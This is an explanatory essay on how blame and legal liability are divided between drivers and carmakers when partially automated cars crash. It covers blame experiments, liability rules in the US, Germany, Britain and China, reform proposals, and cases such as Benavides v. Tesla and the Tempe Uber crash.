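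The first study had 786 American participants, who rated how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it. An earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Who drives and who can step in | What went wrong | Rating of the person | Rating of the machine |
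|---|---|---|---|
| Machine drives, person can step in | Person doesn't correct the machine's mistake | 73 | 57 |
| Machine drives, person can step in | Person overrides a correct decision | 87 | 16 |
| Person drives, machine can step in | Machine doesn't correct the person's mistake | 78 | 53 |
| Person drives, machine can step in | Machine overrides a correct decision | 19 | 84 |

When only the person or only the machine made a mistake, participants put most of the blame on the one that made it. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the person more, whichever role the person had. The machine also got less blame than when two machines both made mistakes, where participants rated each machine's blame at about 68. Participants had rated people and machines as equally competent before reading about the crash, so low expectations of the machine don't seem to explain why it got less blame.

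The two ratings for a missed intervention add up to well over 100, so they aren't shares of a single total. An older rule for causal responsibility, which Douer and Meyer discuss, helps explain this. It gives someone a score of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before their action made the difference. If either driver could have saved the pedestrian by swerving, N is zero for both, and each gets the full score of 1. The rule doesn't explain why participants gave the machine the lower rating.

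People's leniency towards machines is also less certain than the first study suggests. When the person and the machine had both made a mistake, the person's rating was about 17 points higher in the first two studies. The gap was less than 4 points in the third, where the driver had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. It was 11 points in the fourth and less than 3 in the fifth, which had 2,000 participants.

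Other researchers have found no gap, or the opposite one. Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with a total of 628 participants, using examples from driving, medicine and the military. Participants blamed whoever had violated a norm and treated human and machine offenders alike. The more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers, however difficult the situation. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one study in which people held an automated car less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe crash. In another study it cites, people judged the automation more harshly and wanted more compensation for the victims.

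Part of the disagreement may be due to whether the machine has a human partner to share the blame. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in Awad and Levine's second study a lone human driver and a fully automated car had the same rating, 76. People seem to blame mostly whoever made the mistake. Whether they blame a machine less than a person probably depends on the details of the story.

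Awad and Levine worry that juries would put too little pressure on carmakers after crashes where both driver and car failed, and suggest that national safety rules may be needed instead. But their participants read a short text online, whereas real jurors, such as those in the Key Largo case against Tesla, hear evidence and arguments from both sides.

In these stories, the person got more blame for a wrong override than for a missed correction, and the machine got almost none. Drivers who mainly want to avoid blame may therefore decide to do nothing when in doubt, even when gentle braking would be better. But the override in the stories was a swerve into a pedestrian, so people might judge a driver who braked unnecessarily much more leniently.

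### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In 2016 the researcher M. C. Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the system and its maker. Douer and Meyer use the idea to describe operators whose formal duties far exceed their real influence.

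*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports an experiment with 250 participants that supports part of this. In the scenario, a car that has driven well for a long time suddenly asks the driver to take over, the driver fails to do so, and the car crashes. Depending on the version, the driver was paying attention, using the car's screen or daydreaming.

Participants understood that distracted drivers were less aware of the situation and less able to prevent the crash, yet they blamed these drivers about 10 points more than attentive ones on a 100-point scale. How able they thought the driver was to prevent the crash made no significant difference to the blame. It also didn't matter whether the driver had deliberately done something distracting or their mind had wandered. In all versions, participants blamed the driver far more than the car or its manufacturer.

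Many participants said that the driver had chosen to buy or use such a car and should have known what it required. This is the most obvious reply to Elish. An employee may have to work with the system the employer installs, but a private driver can leave the automation off. People even seem to hold passengers to this standard. In Awad and Levine's second study, someone riding in a fully automated car, with no part in its decisions, still received a rating of about 30.

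The reply is convincing for dangers the driver could have foreseen. Someone who switches the system on when they can barely stay awake has made the important decision well before the car makes any mistake. Looking only at the last two seconds would greatly understate their contribution.

This argument is less convincing when switching the system on was sensible. If a driver and system together have fewer serious crashes than the driver alone, using the system reduces the danger to others, so it would be odd to blame the driver for switching it on. The crashes on Volvo's test track also showed that agreeing to supervise doesn't make a driver able to correct every failure. The manufacturer, too, made a choice when it sold a system that depends on supervision, which people are known to do badly.

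Of the 250 participants, 201 never or rarely drove such a car. The few participants who mentioned human limits, such as slow reactions, blamed the driver less, so explaining those limits to people might change their verdicts, but the study didn't test this. It also didn't vary how well the car had driven before the crash, so it can't show whether a good track record makes people more forgiving.

### The sleeping driver

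When a driver overrides a correct decision by the car, Douer and Meyer's measure largely matches public opinion, because the driver determined what happened and people blame them for it. The two differ most when the driver does nothing.

The driver in Fairfield said he was asleep with FSD on when his Tesla hit a patrol car. If that is true, the car alone determined what it did, and his share by the formula is zero. Few people would accept that as a measure of his responsibility. Douer and Meyer wouldn't necessarily either, because they distinguish a person's causal contribution from the duties that come with their role. A supervisor who falls asleep makes no causal contribution because they have abandoned their duty.

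A better test might be how much less the driver contributed than an attentive person could have. An attentive driver would very probably have noticed the well-marked closure in Fairfield and stopped in time, so the sleeping driver fell far short even though he contributed nothing. If a car swerves without warning half a second before an impact, even the best supervisor could hardly change the result, so a driver who does nothing falls short by very little. The public tends to blame both drivers heavily, but only the sleeping driver clearly deserves it.

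## Who is liable when the driver deferred, or overrode, and was wrong?

Suppose a car is driving itself at 40 mph in heavy highway traffic. A van has broken down half in the car's lane, and the van's owner is standing beside it. The car hits the van's owner, whose medical bills and lost earnings come to $1 million. The owner did nothing wrong and can sue the driver, the carmaker or both. Who has to pay depends on what the driver did, whether the car was at Level 2 or Level 3, and where the crash happened.

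### What the van's owner has to prove

A claim against the driver is normally for negligence. The claimant has to show that the driver took less care than a reasonable person would have, and that this caused the injury.

A claim against the carmaker is normally for product liability. In the United States, the owner doesn't usually have to show that the company was careless, but does have to show that a defect made the car unreasonably dangerous. *Litigating Partial Autonomy* (Robertson, 2024) describes three kinds of defect. A car has a manufacturing defect if it departs from the maker's own specifications, for example because a worker fitted a camera at the wrong angle. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative, such as software that brakes more reliably for stationary vehicles, would have reduced a foreseeable danger. It has a warning defect, also called a failure to warn, if the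 instructions were inadequate and better ones could have reduced the harm.

If a manufacturer can foresee that people will ignore a warning, American law generally expects it to adopt a reasonable safer design rather than rely on the warning. Robertson therefore doubts that telling Level 2 drivers to stay attentive is enough, given how badly people supervise automation.

Software defects are hard to prove. Some states let a jury infer a defect from a kind of failure that normally happens only in defective products. Others, including Texas, require the injured person to identify what was wrong, which can mean paying experts to examine code that the maker regards as a trade secret. This may be one reason most people sue the driver. Robertson cites a count of 5,000 to 12,000 negligence claims resolved against American drivers each year, compared with 50 to 200 product-liability claims against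 carmakers.

If the driver and the maker are both responsible, most states use comparative fault, and the jury assigns each a percentage of the blame. Suppose the damages to the van's owner are $1 million, and the jury puts 70% of the blame on the driver and 30% on the maker. The driver has $50,000 of insurance and no savings. In a state where each pays only their own share, the owner gets $300,000 from the maker and $50,000 from the driver. In a state with full joint and several liability, the owner can seek the full amount from either of them, so the maker has to cover what the driver can't pay.

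Comparative fault also limits what drivers can claim for their own injuries. If this driver lost $100,000, the maker would owe them $30,000 in some states but nothing in the many states that reject claims from people who are mostly to blame. Some states, including Nevada, don't reduce strict product-liability claims for the injured person's negligence, so the driver might get the full $100,000 there.

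### Four versions of the crash

In the simplest case, a Level 2 car doesn't slow for the van. The driver sees the van five seconds ahead, assumes the car will brake and does nothing. An American jury would very probably find the driver negligent, because supervising the car includes correcting it, and a reasonable driver would have braked. The maker may be liable too, because its system failed to respond to a stationary van and the maker could have foreseen that some drivers would wait too long. Carmakers often argue that a Level 2 driver is fully responsible, but Robertson thinks this probably misstates current law.

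A lawsuit that raised similar questions settled this summer on undisclosed terms, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026). In 2023, Johna Story, 71, got out of her car on an Arizona highway to direct traffic around vehicles that had crashed in blinding sun. A Tesla using FSD hit and killed her, and her daughter sued Tesla and the driver. A jury would have had to consider whether an attentive driver could have seen her in that glare, and whether the car should have warned the driver that its cameras couldn't. NHTSA later found other crashes in poor visibility in which FSD gave no alert or gave one too late. But the settlement doesn't establish that the car had a defect or show other drivers how a court would divide the blame.

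Now suppose the Level 2 car detects the van and starts to move into the next lane, which is clear. The driver thinks the car is drifting, pulls the wheel back and hits the van's owner. The driver would probably be liable for nearly everything, because the car was steering safely around the van until the driver's correction caused the injury. The maker might still owe a share if its design made the mistake likely, for example if the display didn't show that the car had detected the van. The van's owner could also argue that emergency braking should have reduced the impact after the driver took over.

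At Level 3, the driver may be answering an email when the car fails to slow. If the car issued no takeover request, the driver was using it as intended and probably wasn't negligent. The van's owner would then have to rely mainly on the claim against the maker, and a serious error by the car doesn't automatically prove a defect. If no reasonable alternative design was available and the warnings were adequate, the owner may get nothing from either the driver or the maker, which Robertson calls a liability gap.

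A takeover request can change that result. A driver who has ten seconds' notice but finishes an email before taking over is probably negligent. If the request comes one second before impact, it helps the claim against the maker, because the system left the driver too little time to react.

In the last version, the Level 3 driver looks up from the email, sees the van and grabs the wheel, although the car is already steering around it. The driver has now taken over and must drive with reasonable care, so they would probably be liable. Their liability is less certain than that of the Level 2 driver who pulled the wheel back, because the Level 3 driver had no duty to follow the traffic before looking up. American juries can also make allowances for someone who reacts badly to an emergency they didn't create. If a false takeover request prompted the grab, the maker would probably share the liability.

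### The accelerator in Katy

A crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 resembles the Level 2 override, although it isn't yet clear that the driver chose to override anything. According to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the federal investigators' preliminary report, a Tesla Model 3 with FSD switched on was travelling in daylight along a dry residential street with a 30 mph limit. The driver pressed the accelerator to 100%. At the end of the street, where traffic has to turn right, the car went straight on and hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing someone inside.

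The crash killed Martha Avila, 76. The driver said he had switched on FSD while changing the music and then passed out, according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026). Avila's family has sued him and Tesla, and prosecutors have charged him with manslaughter.

The Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla’s self-driving feature wasn’t to blame in crash* (2026) draws a reasonable first conclusion from the pedal data, which support Tesla's statement that the car's speed came from the driver pressing the pedal, not from FSD. However, the NTSB hasn't yet determined the cause of the crash, and the data can't show why the driver pressed the pedal.

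Marquette University Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* (2026) warns that "overridden" may be misleading. In the Key Largo case, where a jury put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla, the driver had also pressed the accelerator. Trial evidence showed that this cancels Autopilot's speed control but leaves its steering, emergency braking and collision warnings on. The article leaves open whether FSD works the same way. Engadget reported that accelerating disabled FSD in the latest crash, but the NTSB says only that the driver overrode it.

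This could matter a lot in the family's lawsuit, which alleges defective design. If some functions stayed on, the family can ask why the car neither turned right nor braked for a house. They could also argue that a car should refuse full acceleration towards a wall on a 30 mph street. Tesla could answer that drivers sometimes need full power to escape danger, and that a car which ignores the pedal could cause a crash. The family would then have to show that a reasonable design could block full acceleration towards a wall and still allow it when a driver needs to escape danger. If Texas law applies, the family probably can't rely on the crash alone as proof of a defect.

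If the driver did pass out, he didn't choose to override the car. American courts generally don't treat a sudden blackout as negligence unless the driver had reason to expect it. The claim against him would then be weaker, and the family would have more reason to ask whether the car should have detected that he was unconscious.

Investigators found searches such as "tesla fsd too timid" on the driver's phone, according to Engadget's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter for Texas crash that killed a woman*. Prosecutors may use them to argue that he pressed the pedal because he was impatient. The searches are weak evidence of what happened that evening, though they do suggest how he felt about the system.

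### The same crash in Germany

Germany's Road Traffic Act has had rules for Level 3 since 2017. Under section 1a, someone who switches on the automation is still the driver, even while the car steers itself. Section 1b lets that driver turn away from the traffic and the controls, but they must stay alert enough to resume control without delay. They must do so if the system asks them to, or if they realise, or should realise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer hold. Neither section lets a Level 2 driver look away.

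The driver answering an email would normally not be liable if the car failed to brake for the van and gave no warning. That protection would not apply if they had ignored a request to take over, or had kept typing after heavy snow covered the road in a car that wasn't designed for it. It is less clear what they must do if they look up while the car is heading for the van. Their duty depends on whether the conditions for using the system still hold, and a single mistake by the car doesn't necessarily mean they have ended. But a car that plainly isn't braking for a van is good evidence that something has failed, so a driver who has time to brake would be unwise to assume they have no duty to do so.

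For the van's owner, these questions matter less than they would in America. With few exceptions, the car's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for injuries the car causes even if nobody was at fault, and compulsory insurance covers this. The Act caps this liability at €10 million per crash when Level 3 automation caused the harm, twice the usual limit. The van's owner could therefore expect compensation in all four versions without proving a defect. The driver is also personally liable unless they can show they weren't at fault. That would be much easier for the driver who was answering an email than for the Level 2 driver who watched the van approach.

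### Britain's immunity and when it starts

Of Britain's two laws on this, only the older is fully relevant to civil claims today. Part 1 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* has been in force since April 2021. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer has to compensate the victim. Goudkamp explains that the insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible, which could include the maker. The victim doesn't have to prove negligence or a defect, although their own carelessness can reduce the payment.

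Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, a car is "driving itself" only if nobody is controlling it or needs to monitor it. This definition excludes Level 2. In Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), a lawyer argues that it probably also excludes the London robotaxis that still carry a safety driver. So after a Level 2 crash, the other vehicle's owner has to sue the driver for negligence or the maker over a defective product, whether the driver deferred or overrode.

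A person in charge of a Level 3 car can lose their own claim against the insurer if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car start driving itself when that wasn't appropriate. The mistake that loses them the claim may therefore be the decision to switch the system on, made long before the crash.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the role of "user-in-charge" for someone who is in a position to control an authorised automated car but isn't controlling it. The user-in-charge isn't criminally liable for how the car drives, but can still commit offences that concern their own condition or qualifications, such as being drunk or having no licence.

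After the car prompts the person to take over, this immunity lasts for a set period and then normally ends. The person can also keep it after taking control if the offence results from something the car did earlier and they have since driven as a careful and competent driver would. Someone who takes over as the car heads for the van, brakes sensibly and still hits the owner would probably be immune. Someone who grabs the wheel while the car is passing the van safely would not, because their own action caused the crash.

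In a criminal trial, a defendant who relies on the immunity has to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time, and usually that no takeover period had run out, so the outcome could depend on the car's data.

None of this immunity is in force yet. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) lists the parts of the Act that are in force, which mostly concern passenger services, and CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation. Parliament also has to approve the safety principles for authorising cars. Under the draft principles, these cars should be as safe as a careful and competent human driver, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*.

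New limits on advertising take effect sooner. From 7 January 2027, companies may not use terms such as "self-driving" and "drive itself" to market a car to British buyers unless the government has listed or authorised it as able to drive itself. The name Full Self-Driving (Supervised) would therefore break the rules, despite the word "Supervised". Banning the name deals with part of the failure-to-warn problem before anyone is hurt, but it can't stop an owner from concluding, after a month of faultless driving, that the car doesn't need supervision.

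### What "the driver is responsible" means in China

China's position is unclear. The Chinese official quoted by China Daily said that carmakers may share liability at Level 3. But in February 2026 Zougla, a Greek news site, reported that China had passed a law that puts all liability on the driver, however automated the car is. Zougla doesn't name the law, and its claim is probably too sweeping given what the official said.

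Even when a Level 2 driver stays responsible, others can be responsible too. China's Civil Code makes producers liable for harm from defective products. The driver who waited for the car to brake and the one who pulled the wheel back would both have to answer for the crash, but the van's owner might also have a claim against the car's maker if the driver had waited for the car to brake. The Level 3 versions of these cases are still mostly hypothetical for private owners in China.

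### Is a driver safer in law for doing nothing?

A Level 2 driver has a duty to act, so doing nothing is no defence in any of these countries. But a driver who wrongly defers can have less to pay than one who wrongly overrides. The maker may share the liability when the driver doesn't correct the car's mistake, whereas a driver who overrides a correct decision usually bears nearly all of it.

The override threshold, p > c/(c + L), can show how much this matters. Here p is the chance that the car is about to err, L the loss from an uncorrected error and c the cost of a needless override. Now suppose the driver cares only about what they might have to pay. If they would owe a share s of the loss after wrongly deferring, but the whole of c after wrongly overriding, the threshold becomes:

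p > c/(c + sL)

With L at 100, as before, and c at 1 for gentle braking and 50 for a hard swerve, the thresholds are:

| Driver's share after wrongly deferring | Brake gently when p is above | Swerve hard when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 33% |
| 70% | 1.4% | 42% |
| 10% | 9% | 83% |
| 0% | Never | Never |

At a share of 70%, which is plausible for a Level 2 driver, the effect is small. It discourages some worthwhile swerves but hardly affects braking. The effect on braking is even smaller than the braking column shows, because most of c for gentle braking is discomfort, which people don't sue over. A driver who slows down when in doubt runs little legal risk unless someone is close behind.

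The incentive is much stronger at Level 3. A driver who has no legal duty while the car drives has no legal reason to intervene if they look up. Not intervening may be reasonable when they have just looked up from an email, since the car has more information about the traffic than they do. It is harder to defend when they can plainly see a van and only have to brake to avoid it. Britain's immunity partly deals with this by still protecting a driver who takes over carefully, but it doesn't require them to take over before the car prompts them. Germany's rule about obvious circumstances gives drivers some duty to protect themselves and others.

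Few drivers will think about liability in the last two seconds before a crash. They already want to avoid crashing, and insurers usually pay most of the compensation. The law is more likely to influence drivers earlier, when they decide whether to switch the system on or watch the road. It has its greatest effect on manufacturers, who have lawyers and years to plan.

### Three proposals for dividing the blame

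*Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2023) proposes letting courts treat the automation as a "computer driver" and find it negligent if it drove less carefully than an attentive, unimpaired person would have. A computer can't pay damages, so the maker presumably would. The van's owner would then only have to show that a careful person would have braked, not find a defect in the code.

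*The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) also proposes rules for handovers. It distinguishes four modes: testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional. The mode and the rules for moving between modes would determine whether the computer or the person is mainly responsible for avoiding harm at a given time. For part of the takeover, the person could not be found contributorily negligent.

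Under Robertson's proposal of shared responsibility, courts would judge the car and the person as one system, without needing a new kind of driver, and ask whether that system is unreasonably dangerous as people actually use it. If drivers predictably stop watching, their lapses would count as part of the design problem rather than as entirely their own fault.

Rachum-Twaig and Perl (2025), in *Human Liability in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, deal only with Level 3. They propose a new legal role for the person, called a "supervisor". The supervisor's liability would depend on whether the car gave adequate alerts and enough information about the road and its own state.

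| Version of the crash | Computer driver | Car and person as one system | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, driver waits for the car to brake | Maker liable for careless driving by the car; driver probably shares | Both liable if better design would have kept the driver attentive | Not covered |
| Level 2, driver steers back towards the van | Driver liable | Driver mostly liable, unless the design invited the mistake | Not covered |
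| Level 3, car misses the van without warning | Maker liable | Maker liable if the system as a whole was defective | Driver not liable; claim against the maker |
| Level 3, driver grabs the wheel needlessly | Driver liable, unless the protected period applies | Depends on how much time and information the driver had | Depends on what the car had told the driver |

The entries for Level 3 show the main advantage of the computer driver, which is that the van's owner could be compensated when a car makes an obvious mistake but nobody can prove a defect. It would also give makers a reason to correct particular bad behaviour, even in cars with an excellent average record. The length of the protected period is difficult to set. If it were only as long as the average takeover, many drivers would be unprotected, but a much longer period would excuse people who had plenty of time to brake.

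During the protected period, the driver would risk no legal blame for either doing nothing or overriding, so the law wouldn't favour doing nothing. But if the period also covers a driver who grabs the wheel unasked, the van's owner again has nobody to sue, because the car did nothing wrong and the driver is protected. It would be better to start the period only when the car asks for a takeover or makes a mistake that forces one.

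Shared responsibility gives makers the most reason to account for human weakness. They could reduce their liability by monitoring drivers better, or by preventing them from using the system on unsuitable roads instead of listing those roads in a manual. Drivers would still have a reason to watch, since they would keep part of the liability. Robertson would also treat software as a component that courts can judge after each update. A maker that learned of a danger and left the old code running couldn't defend itself by saying the car was as good as any when it left the factory.

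However, judging car and driver together can also help the maker. Robertson quotes an example in which 90% of drivers supervise well and have half the usual risk, while the other 10% supervise badly and have twice the usual risk. The average risk is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.65, or 35% below the usual level, although the drivers who supervise badly account for about 31% of the remaining risk. A court that looked only at the average might find no design defect, and someone hit by one of those drivers would then have no design claim against the maker.

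Lawyers disagree about how much such an average should count. Mark Geistfeld, whom Robertson cites, argues that an autonomous car's design would satisfy the law if the car were at least twice as safe as a conventional one. Gober, a lawyer discussing driverless lorries in FreightWaves' *Autonomous trucking faces growing product liability risks*, says juries in product cases don't ask whether the machine was safer than a person. Gober's view fits the test for design defects better. If a cheap camera would have kept most of the careless tenth watching, a maker that left it out could have avoided many injuries, however good its average. The average would be a much better defence if nobody knew how to improve the design.

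The supervisor role gives makers a reason to tell drivers what the car has recognised and what it is about to do. A display that showed the van and the planned path around it might have prevented the needless grab. If the driver grabbed the wheel anyway, the case for holding them liable would be stronger. But makers might also issue alerts at the slightest doubt to shift liability onto the driver. Courts would therefore have to consider both whether the car gave an alert and whether the alert was useful. The supervisor role also does not help owners of Level 2 cars.

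## Does a history of safe reliance reduce the driver's liability?

A history of safe reliance can reduce a driver's liability, but usually by less than the driver would hope, and a history that includes warnings can increase it. American courts have rarely decided the question directly, because most drivers in these cases settle or plead guilty. The most informative case is *Benavides v. Tesla*, in which a driver told a jury that good experiences with his car had made him too comfortable with it.

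### Benavides v. Tesla

George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, partly to help with the 100-mile drive between Boca Raton and his home in Key Largo, Florida. It had Autopilot, an older Level 2 system that kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed. On the night of 25 April, he dropped his phone during a call and bent down to find it, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light, but the car went straight through at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

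At the trial, McGee said he had become "too comfortable" as he "continued to have good, successful drives", according to courtroom notes in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025). He had expected the car to help if he made a mistake, and he felt it had failed him.

McGee's record was good only in that he hadn't crashed before. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which sent the case to a jury, records that Autopilot locked him out for inattention 23 times in the three months he owned the car, often less than ten minutes after the previous lockout. He frequently got it back by pulling over, shifting into park and then shifting back into drive. On the trip that ended in the crash, he had already been locked out once and was one warning chime away from a second lockout.

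As the trial began, Tesla blamed the crash entirely on McGee's distraction and said that Autopilot had nothing to do with it, according to Fortune (2025). In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) stressed that he had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and argued that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Tesla also pointed out that people dropped their phones before Autopilot existed, and that others have run the same stop sign without it. Both of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted in an ordinary car too.

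The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged the driver's confidence and done too little to limit it. Tesla let Autopilot run on a road that its own manual ruled out, and let drivers clear a lockout in moments. One expert, Alan Moore, said that disabling the steering function for a week after three lockouts would have prevented the crash. The car had also detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound an alert.

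Judge Beth Bloom accepted that McGee had failed in his duty to drive safely, but wrote that this didn't necessarily make him solely responsible, particularly because he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. McGee had called it a "copilot", and Bloom thought a reasonable juror might conclude that he saw himself as a captain with a capable first mate. She was explaining why a jury should decide whether Tesla had warned him properly, and did not find that his expectation was reasonable.

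### How the jury divided the fault

In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It found that a defect in the car and McGee's negligence were both legal causes of the harm, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla owes $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

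The compensation covers only Tesla's third of the losses. For example, the jury valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, and 33% of that is $23.1 million. On the same basis, McGee's share of all the losses would be about $86 million, compared with about $129 million if the jury had blamed him for everything.

McGee never had to pay that share because he had already settled with the victims for an undisclosed sum. He therefore had little to lose by admitting that he had grown too comfortable, and the people suing Tesla had good reason to welcome the admission. The verdict shows how one jury divided the fault when a driver relied too much on his car, but McGee wasn't a defendant, so nobody was in court to argue that his earlier safe drives should excuse him.

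Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those states want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

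The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). By November, Tesla was again blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The court doesn't seem to have ruled yet.

*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that ordinary buyers in 2019 wouldn't have expected a car to take back control while they were steering and accelerating. If the appeal judges agree, drivers like McGee will find it harder to blame the carmaker for their confidence in the car.

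### Was it reasonable to rely on the car?

A driver might use a record of safe reliance on the car to show that relying on it was reasonable or that they weren't aware of a danger, to shift blame to the maker, or to ask for a lighter sentence. Each use depends on a different legal rule, and a record that helps with one may be useless for another.

Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have done if they knew what the driver knew, including how the car behaved on earlier trips. Suppose a car meets the same queue of traffic every morning and always brakes for it, slightly later than its driver would. One morning the driver is watching the road, waits for the car to brake at its usual point, and realises half a second too late that it won't. Hundreds of earlier mornings make that wait more reasonable, but they wouldn't make it reasonable to read a message instead, because a Level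 2 driver has to keep watching the road in case the car doesn't brake.

McGee's record wouldn't have helped him much even by this reasoning. He testified that he knew the car wouldn't detect or stop at stop signs. He also knew the road, which was a few miles from his home. His successful drives may have led him to expect the car to avoid a parked vehicle, but they gave him no reason to think it would stop at that junction.

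In a US federal civil trial, Rule 404 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally prevents drivers from using a history of careful driving to prove that they were careful on the day of the crash. They may be able to introduce evidence of earlier trips for another purpose, such as showing what they knew about the car.

The earlier trips would also have to resemble the one that ended in a crash. Bloom applied a similar requirement to crash tests that Tesla's expert had run on other makers' 2019 cars. She excluded tests in which a car approached the back of a target in its own lane, in daylight, at 25 mph, but allowed tests in which a car approached the side of a target at night at about 60 mph. If a court treated a driver's record in the same way, a thousand safe miles on a motorway would be weak evidence in a case about a crash at a T-junction at night.

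### Did the driver know about the danger?

A good record could in principle be a better defence against recklessness, which depends on what the driver actually knew. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A driver who sincerely believes that the car will stop, because it always has, may not be conscious of the risk. But the Code treats people as criminally negligent if they should have been aware of the risk, so the belief must also be reasonable to be a defence against that charge.

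The best-known prosecution followed a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car was driving itself at night when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had driven the route dozens of times. The NTSB found that she had looked at her phone for about a third of the trip, and identified her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for doing too little about complacency among its test drivers.

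Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which in Arizona requires criminal negligence. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser crime, endangerment, which requires recklessness.

Her plea meant that no jury decided whether all those uneventful trips had kept her from appreciating the danger. That defence would have been difficult, since Uber paid her to watch the road because its software might fail.

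On 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad was using Autopilot in his own Tesla when it left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic. The crash killed Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. A Tesla engineer testified that sensors had detected a hand on the wheel, but the car's data showed no braking in the six minutes before the crash. Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest, which allowed the court to convict him without an admission of guilt, so again no jury considered whether his reliance on Autopilot was a defence.

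Riad's experience with Autopilot might not have helped him much, because California's test for gross negligence is whether a reasonable person in the driver's position would have been aware of the risk. His experience would have helped only if it would also have reassured a reasonable person.

A driver's actual knowledge can still increase their liability. In *People v. Ochoa* (1993), the California Supreme Court held that a drunk driver's previous conviction and attendance at an alcohol-awareness class were relevant to whether he had been grossly negligent. Prosecutors could use lockouts for inattention in much the same way. McGee's 23 lockouts would have made it hard for him to claim that he didn't know he was failing to supervise the car, even though none of them had ended in a crash.

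Tesla has had the same difficulty with its own record. To win punitive damages in a Florida case about a car's design, plaintiffs have to show a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business law firm, argues that Tesla can't have been that reckless because it followed industry standards and kept improving Autopilot's warnings. Bloom let the jury decide, partly because Tesla hadn't followed the NTSB's 2017 recommendation that makers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

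In 2025, a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*. Bloom treated *Banner* as different partly because there seemed to be no evidence in it that Tesla had known of the danger. If the same reasoning applies to drivers, one specific warning could outweigh a long record of generally careful behaviour.

### Could the maker have foreseen it?

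*Benavides* offers the most support for using a good record to shift fault to the maker. Bloom wrote that the plaintiffs had adequately shown that Autopilot's design led drivers, "and McGee in particular", to become complacent and rely on it too much. A maker can foresee crashes if its system works well enough to make people stop watching, but not well enough to be safe when they do.

Tesla had reasons to foresee it. American regulators found that Autopilot combined weak checks on the driver with a high degree of control over the car, although much of their investigation came after McGee's crash. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought that a car with Autopilot could drive itself. Tesla's systems also recorded McGee's lockouts, but according to the plaintiffs' evidence, Tesla neither gave him more training nor significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

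This argument doesn't require the driver to have behaved reasonably. If a driver's carelessness was entirely predictable, both the driver and the maker are at fault. McGee's lockouts, for example, were evidence that he was careless and that Tesla could have known about it.

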